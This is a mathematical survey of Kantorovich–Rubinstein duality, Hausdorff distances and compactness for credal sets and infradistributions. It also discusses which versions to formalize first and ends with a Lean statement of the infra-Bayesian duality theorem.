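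## Are Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, Hausdorff distance and weak compactness needed, and are they available?

The duality theorem needs weak compactness, which Mathlib has, but not Kantorovich–Rubinstein (KR) duality or the Hausdorff distance. The KR distance measures how far apart two distributions are, and the Hausdorff distance extends this to sets of distributions. Both distances matter for later results about whether two beliefs are close. Those results use a form of the KR distance that involves only functions. KR duality equates this form with the least average distance that mass must move to turn one distribution into the other, but none of the results below need the harder half of the duality. No library is known to contain KR duality, but on a compact space it has a short proof from tools already in Mathlib.

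### Closed sets without distances

The duality theorem uses only the weak topology. Kosoy and Appel replaced the KR distance with weak convergence. This did not change which sets of sa-measures are closed, because a sequence of sa-measures that converges in either sense has bounded total mass, and the two kinds of convergence agree for measures of bounded mass on a compact metric space.

The KR and weak topologies can disagree on signed measures. On [0,1], let mₙ = n(δ_{1/n²} − δ₀). If f is 1-Lipschitz, then |mₙ(f)| ≤ n × 1/n² = 1/n, so mₙ tends to zero in the KR distance. But if f(x) = √x, then mₙ(f) = n × 1/n = 1 for every n, so mₙ does not tend to zero weakly. This sequence does not separate the topologies on sa-measures, because an sa-measure (mₙ, b) must have b ≥ n, which grows without bound. But the Hahn–Banach argument takes place in the space of all signed measures, where the two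 topologies differ.

### Price functions and transport plans

Let μ and ν be probability distributions on a compact metric space X with distance d. A function f is 1-Lipschitz if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for all x and y. The KR distance is

KR(μ, ν) = the supremum of μ(f) − ν(f) over all 1-Lipschitz functions f.

The second definition uses transport plans. A transport plan, or coupling, from μ to ν is a probability distribution π on X × X whose first coordinate has distribution μ and whose second has distribution ν. The mass that π puts near (x, y) is the mass it moves from x to y. The second definition is the smallest average of d(x, y) under any such π, and KR duality is the theorem that this minimum equals KR(μ, ν).

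*Generalized Kantorovich-Rubinstein Duality beyond Hausdorff and Kantorovich* (Wild, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) explains the theorem in terms of prices. Let f(x) be the price of a commodity at x. If f is 1-Lipschitz, nobody can profit by buying a unit in one place, paying to transport it and selling it in another. The difference between the average prices under the two distributions is the most one could offer a haulier to move everything.

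One half of the theorem takes a line to prove. If π is a plan from μ to ν and f is 1-Lipschitz, then

μ(f) − ν(f) = the average of f(x) − f(y) under π ≤ the average of d(x, y) under π.

The KR distance is therefore at most the average distance that any transport plan moves the mass, and at least the difference between any 1-Lipschitz function's averages under the two measures. For example, let μ put mass 1/2 at each end of [0,1], and let ν be the point mass at 1/2. Moving all the mass to the middle moves it an average distance of 1/2, so the KR distance is at most 1/2. The 1-Lipschitz function f(x) = |x − 1/2| has average 1/2 under μ and 0 under ν, so the KR distance is exactly 1/2.

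The harder half is showing that such a match always exists, and whether it does depends on how transport cost is defined. Wild and colleagues consider the distributions (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3) on two points at distance 1. The optimal plan moves mass 1/3, so its cost is 1/3, which equals the KR distance. If the cost is instead the square root of the average squared distance, the minimum is √(1/3), about 0.58, but the corresponding dual formula gives at most 1/3.

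### A minimax argument

The following lemma proves the harder half and will also give a formula for the Hausdorff distance. Let K be a compact convex set, and let Φ be a family of continuous affine functions on K that contains every weighted average of its members. *If at each point of K some function in Φ is greater than r, then a single function in Φ is greater than r on all of K.*

For each φ in Φ, the points where φ > r form an open set. These sets cover K, so by compactness the sets for finitely many functions φ₁, …, φ_k also cover K. The map q ↦ (φ₁(q), …, φ_k(q)) sends K to a compact convex set in k-dimensional space, and no point of this set has all its entries at or below r. A hyperplane therefore strictly separates it from the set of points whose entries are all at most r. None of the hyperplane's coefficients can be negative, because entries in the second set can be arbitrarily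 low. After rescaling, the coefficients add up to 1, and the average of φ₁, …, φ_k with these weights is greater than r on all of K.

This is a special case of Sion's minimax theorem, which gives conditions for exchanging a minimum over one variable with a maximum over another. This case needs only finite-dimensional separation.

To prove the harder half of KR duality, suppose that every plan from μ to ν costs more than r. Let K be the set of all probability distributions π on X × X. For each pair of continuous functions f and g, define

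φ(π) = μ(f) + ν(g) + the average of d(x, y) − f(x) − g(y) under π.

If π is a plan from μ to ν, the terms in f and g cancel, and φ(π) is its cost, which is greater than r. If one of π's marginals is wrong, the terms in some f or g don't cancel, and multiplying that function by a large enough number of the right sign makes φ(π) greater than r. By the lemma, a single pair f, g makes φ(π) greater than r for every π, including the point masses. So if c is the minimum of d(x, y) − f(x) − g(y), then μ(f) + ν(g) + c > r.

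Now let F(x) be the minimum over y of d(x, y) − g(y). F is 1-Lipschitz, and F(x) ≥ f(x) + c by the choice of c. Taking y = x gives F(x) ≤ −g(x). Therefore

μ(F) − ν(F) ≥ μ(f) + c + ν(g) > r.

So if every plan costs more than r, the KR distance is also greater than r. This proves the theorem.

### When the masses differ

The minimal points of an infradistribution can have different masses, and the definitions above then fail. If m and m′ have different masses, adding a constant to f can make m(f) − m′(f) arbitrarily large, so the supremum is infinite. No transport plan exists either, since moving mass does not change its total.

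Kosoy and Appel fix this by allowing only 1-Lipschitz functions with values in [−1,1], which gives a bounded-Lipschitz distance. For probability distributions on a space of diameter at most 2, it equals the KR distance already defined, because adding a constant can move any 1-Lipschitz function into that range without changing μ(f) − ν(f). The distance between two pairs (m, b) and (m′, b′) is KR(m, m′) + |b − b′|. In the running example, with the two outcomes at distance 1, the pairs (5/6, 1/2; 0) and (1/3, 1/3; 1/3) differ by 2/3 in mass and 1/3 in b, so their distance is 1.

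This distance also has a transport form. In *Relative Optimal Transport*, Bubenik and Elchesen (2024) let a transport plan send mass to, or borrow it from, a chosen part of the space that serves as a reservoir. They prove a version of KR duality in which the price functions are the 1-Lipschitz functions that vanish on the reservoir. When X has diameter at most 2, we recover the bounded-Lipschitz distance by adding one new point at distance 1 from every point of X and using it as the reservoir. Restricted to X, the 1-Lipschitz functions that vanish at the new point are exactly the 1-Lipschitz functions with values between −1 and 1, which are the price functions for the bounded-Lipschitz distance.

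For example, we can turn δ₀ into half a unit of mass at 0.1 by moving half a unit, which adds 0.05, and discarding the other half, which adds 0.5, for a total of 0.55. The dual function 1 − x gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, so this total is the minimum.

A formalizer can use the bounded-Lipschitz definition without building any of this transport theory. The transport form helps with estimating a distance by hand, and the easy inequality is enough for that.

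### Hausdorff distance and lower expectations

The Hausdorff distance between two sets is at most r if every point of either set has points of the other at distance r or arbitrarily little more. For nonempty compact sets A and B of distributions, it is the larger of

- the maximum over P in A of the distance from P to the nearest point of B, and
- the maximum over Q in B of the distance from Q to the nearest point of A.

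For a coin whose two faces are at distance 1, the KR distance between two distributions is the difference between their probabilities of heads. If evidence narrows that probability from [0.28, 0.7] to [0.4, 0.5], the ends of the interval move by 0.12 and 0.2, so the Hausdorff distance between the two credal sets is 0.2. The worst-case values of bets on the coin change by the same amounts. The worst-case value of a bet paying 1 on heads rises from 0.28 to 0.4, and that of a bet paying 1 on tails rises from 0.3 to 0.5.

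This is true in general. Write h_A(f) for the lowest expected value of f over A. If A and B are nonempty, compact and convex, then their Hausdorff distance equals

the supremum of |h_A(f) − h_B(f)| over all 1-Lipschitz functions f.

The supremum cannot exceed the Hausdorff distance D. For any 1-Lipschitz f, there is a P in A with P(f) = h_A(f), and a Q in B within D of P. So h_B(f) ≤ Q(f) ≤ P(f) + D = h_A(f) + D. Exchanging A and B gives h_A(f) ≤ h_B(f) + D.

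For the other direction, suppose some P in A is more than r away from every Q in B. Then for each Q there is a 1-Lipschitz f with Q(f) − P(f) > r. A weighted average of 1-Lipschitz functions is also 1-Lipschitz, so the minimax lemma gives a single f that satisfies this inequality for every Q in B. Hence h_B(f) > P(f) + r ≥ h_A(f) + r. Convexity matters here because a set containing just two distributions has the same worst cases as the segment between them, but is at a positive Hausdorff distance from it.

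Wild and colleagues proved a duality of this kind for convex sets of distributions and found that it makes the distances more efficient to compute. They work with finitely supported distributions, whereas the proof above covers every distribution on a compact metric space. Neither half of that proof uses a transport plan.

The restriction to 1-Lipschitz f matters a lot. On [0,1], compare the set {δ₀} with the segment from δ₀ to δ_{1/n}. The farthest point of the segment from δ₀ is δ_{1/n}, at distance 1/n, so the Hausdorff distance is 1/n. But some continuous function with values in [0,1] is 1 at 0 and 0 at 1/n, so its worst-case expectation is 1 over {δ₀} and 0 over the segment. The largest difference over C(X,[0,1]) is therefore 1 for every n, even though the two beliefs disagree only about a shift of 1/n in the outcome.

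### Upper-complete sets

Infradistributions are not compact, because upper completion adds pairs with arbitrarily large b, but the Hausdorff distance between two of them is at most 1. If (m, b) belongs to an infradistribution H, then (m, b + 1) has a value of at least 1 at every f in C(X,[0,1]), so it belongs to every other infradistribution over X.

The formula also survives, with one adjustment. For infradistributions H and H′ over a compact space, the Hausdorff distance equals the supremum of

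|h(g) − h′(g)| / max(1, Lip(g))

over all Lipschitz functions g with values in [0,1], where Lip(g) is the smallest Lipschitz constant of g. The division is necessary because h need not scale in proportion to g, so the 1-Lipschitz functions alone may not reveal the whole difference.

To see where it comes from, suppose that a pair (m, b) in H is at a distance greater than r > 0 from every pair in H′. The minimax argument gives a 1-Lipschitz function f with values in [−1,1] and a number e between −1 and 1 such that

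(m′ − m)(f) + e(b′ − b) ≥ r for every (m′, b′) in H′.

Finitely many choices of f and e cover H′, even though it is not compact. The choice f = 0, e = 1 covers the pairs with b′ > b + r, the choice f = 1, e = 0 covers those with m′(1) > m(1) + r, and the remaining pairs form a compact set. The separation may no longer be strict, so the inequality has ≥. It must still hold after adding large multiples of an sa-measure to a pair in H′, which forces 0 ≤ f ≤ e everywhere. If e were 0, f would be 0 too, which is impossible. So g = f/e has values in [0,1] and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/e, and h′(g) − h(g) ≥ r/e. Dividing by max(1, Lip(g)), which is at most 1/e, leaves at least r.

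The square-root example illustrates the formula. Over a single point, √t and t differ most at t = 1/4, where the difference is 1/4. The pair (1, 0) belongs to the infradistribution for t, and the nearest pair in the infradistribution for √t is (1, 1/4), which is also 1/4 away.

In their 2020 theory, Kosoy and Appel allow functions with any bounded values and use the supremum of

|h(f) − h′(f)| / max(1, Lip(f), ‖f‖),

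which they call the infra-KR distance. *LBIT Proofs 6* contains a proof that this is at least the Hausdorff distance and at most twice it. The factor of 2 turns out to be unnecessary. Let s = max(1, Lip(f), ‖f‖). The values of two pairs at f differ by at most s·KR(m, m′) + |b − b′|, which is at most s times the distance between the pairs. The infra-KR distance is therefore no greater than the Hausdorff distance, and the two are equal. The published estimate compares the pairs at f/s and at 0 separately, so it counts part of the error twice.

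Allowing unbounded values caused another problem. Over a single point, let hₙ(t) = min(t, n) and h(t) = t, where t can be any real number. Then hₙ does not converge to h in the infra-KR distance, even though hₙ(t) = t for each fixed t once n is large enough. The distance is 1 for every n, because (t − n)/t approaches 1 as t grows. Appel later replaced ‖f‖ with ‖f‖² in the denominator. The distance is then the maximum of (t − n)/t², which is 1/(4n) at t = 2n, so hₙ converges to h. If functions have values in [0,1], as in the compact theory, hₙ and h are identical and the problem doesn't arise.

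### Results that need a distance

These distances are most clearly useful for proving that a repeated process converges. Suppose a system in state x moves to a new state whose distribution is in a credal set K(x). Kosoy and Appel prove that if, for some c < 1, the Hausdorff distance between K(x) and K(x′) is always at most c·d(x, x′), then the process leaves exactly one credal set unchanged, and repeating the process from any starting credal set leads to that one.

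This follows from the formula for the Hausdorff distance. If f is 1-Lipschitz, its worst-case value after one step, as a function of the current state, has Lipschitz constant at most c. The worst-case values of f under two beliefs after the step therefore differ by at most c times the distance between the beliefs before it. Since this holds for every such f, each step shrinks the distance between beliefs to at most c times what it was. If the space of credal sets is complete, the Banach fixed-point theorem then gives the result.

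For example, suppose the probability of heads on the next flip is between 0.4 and 0.6 after heads, and between 0.3 and 0.5 after tails. The Hausdorff distance between these two intervals is 0.1, so c = 0.1. An agent that knows nothing about the first flip starts with the interval [0, 1] for the probability of heads. Its intervals for later flips are [0.3, 0.6], then [0.33, 0.56], and so on, converging to [1/3, 5/9]. The weak topology alone could not give such a rate of convergence. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (Caprio, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar theorem for continuous time.

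Appel uses the KR distance differently, to decide when a problem involving a predictor is fair. In these problems, the outcome may depend on what the predictor expected the agent to do. Kosoy and Appel translate them into ordinary causal problems by adding an imaginary state called Nirvana. If the agent contradicts the prediction, it enters Nirvana and receives a reward of 1 forever. An agent that assumes the worst will then ignore the possibility of a wrong prediction, as long as the reward in Nirvana is large enough to make up for any harm that a wrong prediction does.

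Appel's condition makes this precise. Let rewards lie between 0 and x, and let the agent discount a reward n steps ahead by γⁿ, where γ < 1. Two histories that first differ at step n are at distance γⁿ. If utilities are normalized so that a constant reward of 1 is worth 1, the two histories' utilities differ by at most xγⁿ. Let μ be a distribution over histories that could follow a wrong prediction. As γ tends to 1, the condition requires, in the limit, that

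x × (the KR distance from μ to the nearest distribution that could follow a correct prediction)

be no greater than the average of γⁿ under μ, where n is the step at which the agent contradicts the prediction. (A history in which this never happens counts as 0.) The left side limits how much utility the wrong prediction can cost, and the right side is the value of Nirvana.

Suppose that x = 1 and that a wrong prediction changes the history from step 1 onwards with probability 0.1. The transport plan that moves only the affected mass gives an upper bound of 0.1γ on the KR distance. If the agent contradicts the prediction at step 2 with probability 0.2, Nirvana is worth 0.2γ², which is enough to make the problem fair whenever γ ≥ 1/2. If that probability were only 0.01, showing that the problem is unfair would require a lower bound on the distance, which a price function provides. Neither calculation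 needs the harder half of KR duality.

### Compactness of measures and of beliefs

Most of the compactness used in this theory comes from the Banach–Alaoglu theorem. For any normed space V, the continuous linear functionals on V with norm at most R form a compact set in the topology of pointwise convergence. By the Riesz theorem, the probability distributions on a compact space X are the positive functionals on C(X) that send the constant function 1 to 1. These form a closed subset of the unit ball, so the set of probability distributions is compact in the weak topology.

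The Compactness Lemma for sa-measures also needs a compact set of signed measures, which can be built from non-negative measures. The non-negative measures with mass at most R form a compact set, because each is a number in [0, R] times a probability distribution. Subtraction is continuous, so the differences of two such measures also form a compact set, and this set contains every signed measure whose total positive and negative mass is at most R. This construction avoids applying Banach–Alaoglu directly, which would require identifying every functional on C(X) with a signed measure, the result missing from Mathlib.

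The proof of the duality for Polish spaces used Prokhorov's theorem, which is needed only when X is not compact and mass can escape from every compact set.

Some results require the space of beliefs to be compact as well. For credal sets over a compact metric space, Caprio and colleagues derive this from the standard theorem that the space of nonempty compact subsets of a compact metric space is compact in the Hausdorff distance. They only have to check that a limit of convex sets is convex. They also show that a credal set is determined by its worst-case or best-case values on a countable dense family of functions, and they characterize the sequences of values that can arise.

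A countable family of functions also gives a compactness proof for infradistributions, which are not themselves compact sets. If the functionals of a sequence of infradistributions all have Lipschitz constant L, some subsequence of them converges at every function in a countable dense subset of C(X,[0,1]). Because the functionals share a Lipschitz constant, the subsequence converges at every f in C(X,[0,1]). The limit is concave, monotone, normalized and Lipschitz, so by the duality theorem it comes from an infradistribution.

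The subsequence also converges in Hausdorff distance. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, the functions with values in [0,1] and Lipschitz constant at most R form a compact set in C(X), so the functionals converge uniformly on it. Functions with a larger Lipschitz constant add at most 1/R to the formula for the Hausdorff distance, and R can be as large as we like. The infradistributions with a common Lipschitz constant L therefore form a compact space. Convergence in this space doesn't depend on the metric chosen for X, since convergence at every f doesn't involve a metric. For Polish spaces, the corresponding proof in *LBIT Proofs 6* is much longer and has to cut off each set at a maximum value of b.

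The common constant is essential. Over a single point, the functionals min(Lt, 1) for L = 1, 2, 3, … approach a function that is 0 at 0 and 1 everywhere else. The limit is discontinuous, and no subsequence converges in Hausdorff distance.

### What the libraries contain

As before, "none known" leaves open the possibility of work outside the main libraries.

| Result | Mathlib | Isabelle and its Archive |
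|---|---|---|
| Weak convergence of finite measures | In the library | Archive entry (2024) |
| Lévy–Prokhorov metric | In the library | Archive entry (2024) |
| Banach–Alaoglu theorem | In the library, for normed spaces | Special case (2024) |
| Prokhorov's theorem | Compactness results of this type in the library by June 2026 | Archive entry (2024) |
| Hausdorff distance | `Metric.hausdorffDist` | In an Archive entry on hyperbolic spaces |
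| Compactness of the space of compact subsets | In the library, through the type `NonemptyCompacts` | None known |
| Transport plans and their costs | No general interface in June 2026 | Couplings of discrete distributions |
| KR duality | None known | None known |
| Sion's minimax theorem | Lean proof by Antoine Chambert-Loir and Anatole Dedecker; avoidable here | None known |

Library support for weak compactness has improved the most. When Hirata compared the libraries in February 2025, both Mathlib and Isabelle had the Lévy–Prokhorov metric and a proof that it gives the weak topology on probability measures, but only Isabelle had Prokhorov's theorem. The Lean problem page *Monge–Kantorovich existence theorem*, with solutions from June 2026, lists Prokhorov-type compactness results among the tools already in Mathlib.

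According to the same page, Mathlib had no dedicated interface for couplings or transport costs. The problem was to prove that a minimum-cost transport plan exists between any two distributions on Polish spaces, for any continuous non-negative cost. ByteDance's Seed Prover, Harmonic's Aristotle and Logical Intelligence's Aleph Prover, all AI provers, solved it on 2 and 3 June. Their proofs use the benchmark's own definitions of couplings and cost, so proving the theorem does not add it to Mathlib. The theorem is also weaker than KR duality, because it guarantees a minimum-cost plan without relating that plan's cost to Lipschitz functions. On a compact space with a continuous cost, existence is easy to prove, since the plans form a compact set and the total cost depends continuously on the plan.

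The missing interface would not delay work on infradistributions. The function form of the KR distance requires only integrals and Lipschitz functions, and the minimax lemma requires only compactness and a separating hyperplane in finitely many dimensions. To prove KR duality on compact spaces, a formalizer could define transport plans as measures on X × X with the right marginals and then apply the minimax lemma.

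The Lévy–Prokhorov metric cannot simply replace the KR distance, even though both give the weak topology on distributions over a compact space. Roughly, two distributions are within ε in the Lévy–Prokhorov metric if they can be made to agree, except on mass ε, by moving mass a distance of at most ε. If we take a point mass at 0 and move 0.1 of its mass to the point 0.1, the result is 0.01 from the original in the KR distance but 0.1 in the Lévy–Prokhorov metric. The formula with worst-case expectations holds for the KR distance, so using that formula in Lean would require defining a new metric on probability measures. Mathlib puts the Lévy–Prokhorov metric on a separate copy of the type of probability measures, and the KR distance could go on another.

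The Hausdorff distance between unbounded sets can be infinite, and in that case Mathlib's real-valued version, `Metric.hausdorffDist`, returns 0, as if the sets were the same. For infradistributions over a compact space, the bound of 1 rules this out, but a formal proof has to establish that bound before using the distance. A formalizer can avoid the issue by using the version with values in [0, ∞] or by defining the distance directly from the functionals.

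The Rocq library MathComp-Analysis has Tychonoff's theorem and a version of Arzelà–Ascoli, which could support a compactness proof on the functional side of the duality. It has no known general theory of weak convergence or optimal transport.

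## Which version should be formalized first, and how should it be written?

The best version to formalize first is the original one on compact spaces, written as a theory of functionals on C(X,[0,1]). Without normalization, it contains the other versions in use as special cases, and with suitable definitions it needs no measure theory until the last step. However, recent learning theory uses only credal sets and does not depend on the duality theorem, so credal sets are the better starting point for someone whose goal is a formal regret bound.

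### Five versions of a belief

In the **crisp version**, a belief is a credal set, which is a nonempty closed convex set of probability distributions. The bandit results of Kosoy and of Kosoy and Pathak use this version, as does the teaching sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which uses only credal sets "for mathematical simplicity".

The credal sets in these results are often very simple. In one of Kosoy's examples, an algorithm sets a city's traffic lights without knowing whether residents will drive to the beach or the cinema. The average total number of trips is an unknown constant, and the credal set contains every distribution with that average. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) describes a class of problems with one recommended action in each state. The belief about that action contains every distribution for which the average of r + f(s′) is at least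 some constant c, where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and f is a given function. The belief about any other action places no constraint on the outcome.

Kosoy and Pathak model outcomes as points of a ball. The credal set for arm x contains every distribution whose mean lies in K(x), the part of the ball where certain linear equations hold. Since the reward is linear in the outcome, its worst expected value is its minimum over K(x). Their warm-up algorithm, whose regret grows like T^(2/3), records what it has learned in an ellipsoid and enlarges it when an average of observations falls outside. A formal proof would need linear algebra and bounds on how far averages deviate from their means, but little about credal sets beyond the definition.

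In the **finite a-measures** version, X is finite and a belief is a finite list of a-measures, so h is the minimum of finitely many affine functions. The software of Aryal and colleagues implements this version. In one of their experiments, two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, but in a risky world the better arm occasionally gives a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is better and assumes the worst about whether the world is risky. When 99% of worlds were risky, its median regret was 9.6, compared with about 610 for a Bayesian agent that assigned risky worlds a 1% probability. When only 1% were risky, its median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

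Even when X is finite, a belief may need infinitely many pairs to generate it. For example, when X is a single point, √t is not the minimum of any finite collection of lines, so this software could only approximate it. A theorem about the software must therefore assume that finitely many pairs generate the belief.

The original definition uses **sa-measures on a compact space**. It allows signed measures in the sets, and its functionals take [0,1]-valued functions as arguments. The dynamically consistent update and the duality theorem are both stated for this definition.

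Appel came to prefer a-measures whose mass plus b is at most 1, because each pair (m, b) is then a probability distribution on a slightly larger space. This space adds two points to X, one worth 1 and one worth 0. The point worth 1 has mass b, and the point worth 0 has the remaining mass, 1 − m(1) − b. Every belief of this kind therefore comes from a credal set on the larger space, and h has Lipschitz constant 1. Appel used this version to determine which compact metrizable spaces have a map that sends each belief about the space to an "average" point of it.

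An updated belief is in this class before normalization, but not necessarily afterwards. In the running example, the two pairs have totals of 0.9 and 0.7 before normalization, which raises the first total to 4/3.

A contribution is a non-negative measure with mass at most 1. A **homogeneous ultracontribution** is a nonempty, closed, convex set Θ of contributions that also contains every contribution smaller than one of its members. Its value at f ≥ 0 is the largest θ(f) over θ in Θ, which is the worst case if f is a loss. Infra-Bayesian logic, a language for writing down hypotheses, uses these sets as its predicates. "And" is intersection, which is never empty because every such set contains the zero measure, whereas two credal sets may have no distribution in common.

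If utility is 1 minus loss, a contribution θ gives the utility function f the value

1 − θ(1 − f) = θ(f) + 1 − θ(1),

so θ corresponds to the a-measure (θ, 1 − θ(1)), whose mass and number b add up to exactly 1. For example, (0.2, 0.2) corresponds to (0.2, 0.2; 0.6). Reducing θ removes mass and adds the same amount to b, which is one of the two changes that generate the sa-measures. If an update values the excluded outcomes at 1, it keeps this total at 1, even after normalization. In terms of loss, such an update just deletes the excluded mass and rescales.

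This version also has the shortest duality proof. Suppose a non-negative measure θ₀ is not in Θ. By Hahn–Banach, there are a continuous f and a number r with θ₀(f) > r and θ(f) ≤ r for every θ in Θ. Let f₊ be the larger of f and 0. Then θ₀(f₊) ≥ θ₀(f) > r. For any θ in Θ, the restriction of θ to the region where f > 0 is also in Θ. The integral of f against this restriction is θ(f₊), so θ(f₊) ≤ r. The values of Θ at non-negative functions therefore determine Θ.

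| Version | Functional | Update | Where it is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisp sets | Concave, with h(s + tf) = s + t·h(f) | Can leave the class | Bandits, online decision-making, teaching |
| Finite a-measures | Minimum of finitely many affine functions | Stays in the class | Software |
| Sa-measures, compact X | Concave, monotone, uniformly continuous, normalized | Stays in the class | The 2020 theory |
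| Mass plus b at most 1 | Minimum over a-measures with that bound | Normalization can leave the class | Appel's theorem on averages |
| Homogeneous ultracontributions | Maximum of θ(f) | Stays in the class if excluded outcomes have no loss | Infra-Bayesian logic |

(The table assumes that each update can be normalized.)

Every row of the table describes a kind of inframeasure, once the last row is restated with utility instead of loss. A formalization that starts with inframeasures can therefore define the other versions by adding conditions, whereas one that starts with credal sets would have to rebuild its definitions to handle updates. The original version is also the one whose published proof has a gap, so we would learn the most from checking it.

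Functionals on [0,1]-valued functions are a reasonable first target, although later parts of the theory use all bounded continuous functions. Appel moved to that larger domain after spending a month trying to make certain operations, including the supremum of two beliefs, behave well on the smaller one. But the [0,1]-valued version matches agents with bounded utility, and its crisp functionals extend automatically to the larger domain by the rule for h(s + tf).

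### Sets or functionals first

If an infradistribution is defined as a functional, the earlier formulas for pushforward, mixture and updating become one-line definitions, as does the worst case over two beliefs, f ↦ min(h₁(f), h₂(f)).

The proofs that these are infradistributions are short too. Composing with a continuous map g from X to Y preserves order, constants and weighted averages, and never increases the distance between two functions, so the pushforward inherits every property of h. For a countable mixture, only uniform continuity needs an argument. The sum of the first n terms is uniformly continuous, and the remaining terms contribute at most their total weight, which tends to zero as n grows.

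With sets, each operation also requires a proof that the result is closed and upper-complete. For example, if g sends all of X to one point of Y, the image of an infradistribution contains only pairs whose measures are supported on that point, so one has to take the upper completion again. For a mixture, one has to prove that the weighted sums of pairs form a closed set.

Sets are better for other purposes. In a bandit problem, the adversary picks a distribution from a credal set, and the functional alone has no distributions to pick. Software stores pairs. Intersection is immediate for sets, whereas the corresponding operation on functionals on all bounded functions assigns to f the supremum of

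p·h₁(f₁) + (1 − p)·h₂(f₂)

over all p, f₁ and f₂ with pf₁ + (1 − p)f₂ ≤ f.

A formalizer should therefore define infradistributions as functionals, prove the duality theorem early, and use it to switch to sets when a result needs them. Pushforward, mixture and updating make good first tests because their proofs are short and likely to expose a mistake in the definition of h before much else depends on that definition.

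### A cone defined without measures

Let C(X)\* be the space of continuous linear functionals ℓ on C(X), with the **weak-star topology**, the counterpart for functionals of the weak topology on measures. The points of the ambient space are pairs (ℓ, b), where b is a real number. In place of the sa-measures, take

S = {(ℓ, b) : ℓ(f) + b ≥ 0 for every f in C(X,[0,1])}.

S is a closed convex cone because it is an intersection of closed half-spaces whose boundaries pass through (0, 0).

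If ℓ is integration against a signed measure m, belonging to S is equivalent to the original condition b ≥ N(m), as shown earlier. The proof needs continuous functions f for which m(f) is close to −N(m), and Urysohn's lemma can replace the density theorem for L¹ in constructing them. For any ε > 0, choose disjoint closed sets K₊ and K₋ that contain all but ε of the positive and negative mass respectively. Some f in C(X,[0,1]) is 0 on K₊ and 1 on K₋, so m(f) ≤ −N(m) + 2ε.

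Nothing else in the convex analysis requires splitting a measure into positive and negative parts. For instance, compactness needs a bound on the size of ℓ. Taking f = 0 shows that b ≥ 0 for every (ℓ, b) in S. If g is in C(X,[0,1]), then so is 1 − g, and the two inequalities together give

−b ≤ ℓ(g) ≤ ℓ(1) + b.

A function f with values in [−1,1] is the difference of max(f, 0) and max(−f, 0), which are both in C(X,[0,1]), so |ℓ(f)| ≤ ℓ(1) + 2b. The pairs in S with given upper bounds on ℓ(1) and b therefore form a compact set by the Banach–Alaoglu theorem. Mathlib has this theorem in the form needed here.

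The proof that minimal points exist relied on every nonzero sa-measure having a positive value at the constant function 1/2. This fact also has a proof without measures. For any f in C(X,[0,1]), the value of a pair at 1/2 is the average of its values at f and 1 − f. If the pair is in S and its value at 1/2 is 0, then its values at f and 1 − f must both be 0. This holds for every f, so the pair is (0, 0).

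None of this uses a metric on X. The convex analysis works for any compact space. The Riesz theorem for positive functionals requires only that X also be Hausdorff, meaning that any two distinct points lie in disjoint open sets.

### The domain of h

Defining h only on C(X,[0,1]) avoids the value −∞ but slightly complicates the Lean formalization. Mathlib defines concavity on a convex subset for functions whose domain is a whole vector space, and C(X,[0,1]) is not a vector space. One could let h take arbitrary real values outside C(X,[0,1]) and require its properties only inside. But then two functionals that agree on every utility function could differ outside C(X,[0,1]) and count as different objects, so the correspondence with sets would not be one-to-one.

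It is better to make C(X,[0,1]) its own type and write out the concavity inequality. When a proof needs a function on the whole space, it can cut f off at 0 and 1 before applying h. The extended function is concave on the functions f ≥ 0, which is where the separation argument uses it. It is not concave everywhere. For example, when X is a single point and h(t) = t, the extended function is 0 for negative t and then rises, so its graph bends upwards at 0.

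### The theorem in Lean

The following statement is in Lean's style, with conversions between types omitted.

```lean
variable {X : Type*} [TopologicalSpace X] [CompactSpace X]

abbrev Util (X) := {f : C(X, ℝ) // 0 ≤ f ∧ f ≤ 1}
abbrev Pair (X) := WeakDual ℝ C(X, ℝ) × ℝ

def value (M : Pair X) (f : Util X) : ℝ := M.1 f + M.2
def saCone : Set (Pair X) := {M | ∀ f, 0 ≤ value M f}
def expect (H : Set (Pair X)) (f : Util X) : ℝ := ⨅ M : H, value M f
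def above (h : Util X → ℝ) : Set (Pair X) := {M | ∀ f, h f ≤ value M f}

structure IsInfraFun (h : Util X → ℝ) : Prop where
  concave : ∀ f g u p, 0 ≤ p → p ≤ 1 → u = p • f + (1 - p) • g →
              p * h f + (1 - p) * h g ≤ h u
  mono    : Monotone h
  cont    : UniformContinuous h
  zero    : h 0 = 0
  one     : h 1 = 1

structure IsInfraSet (H : Set (Pair X)) : Prop where
  sa       : H ⊆ saCone
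  nonempty : H.Nonempty
  closed   : IsClosed H
  convex   : Convex ℝ H
  upper    : ∀ M ∈ H, ∀ S ∈ saCone, M + S ∈ H
  minimal  : ∀ M ∈ H, (∀ S ∈ saCone, M - S ∈ H → S = 0) →
               ∀ f : Util X, 0 ≤ M.1 f
  cont     : UniformContinuous (expect H)
  zero     : expect H 0 = 0
  one      : expect H 1 = 1

theorem duality (H : Set (Pair X)) (h : Util X → ℝ) :
    IsInfraSet H ∧ h = expect H ↔ IsInfraFun h ∧ H = above h
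```

`Util X` is C(X,[0,1]), `WeakDual` is C(X)\* with the weak-star topology, and `⨅` is an infimum. The last two lines contain the whole theorem. From left to right, the expectation functional of an infradistribution has the five properties, and the set recovered from that functional is the original infradistribution. From right to left, a functional with the five properties gives an infradistribution, and the functional recovered from that set is the original one.

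The hypotheses do the following work:

- `CompactSpace X` gives C(X) its norm. On a non-compact space, the final step to ordinary measures can fail, as it does for the lim inf functional.
- `closed`, `convex` and `upper` select the largest set with given expectations. Without them, many sets would share one h, and `H = above h` would be false for most of them.
- `minimal` requires the functional part of every minimal point to be positive. It corresponds to `mono`. There is no need to add b ≥ 0, which follows from `sa` by taking f = 0.
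- `cont`, `zero` and `one` are the same conditions on both sides, so they need no translation.
- `nonempty` is redundant here, because Lean gives the empty set an expectation of 0 everywhere and `one` then fails. It is worth keeping for inframeasures, which need not satisfy `one`.

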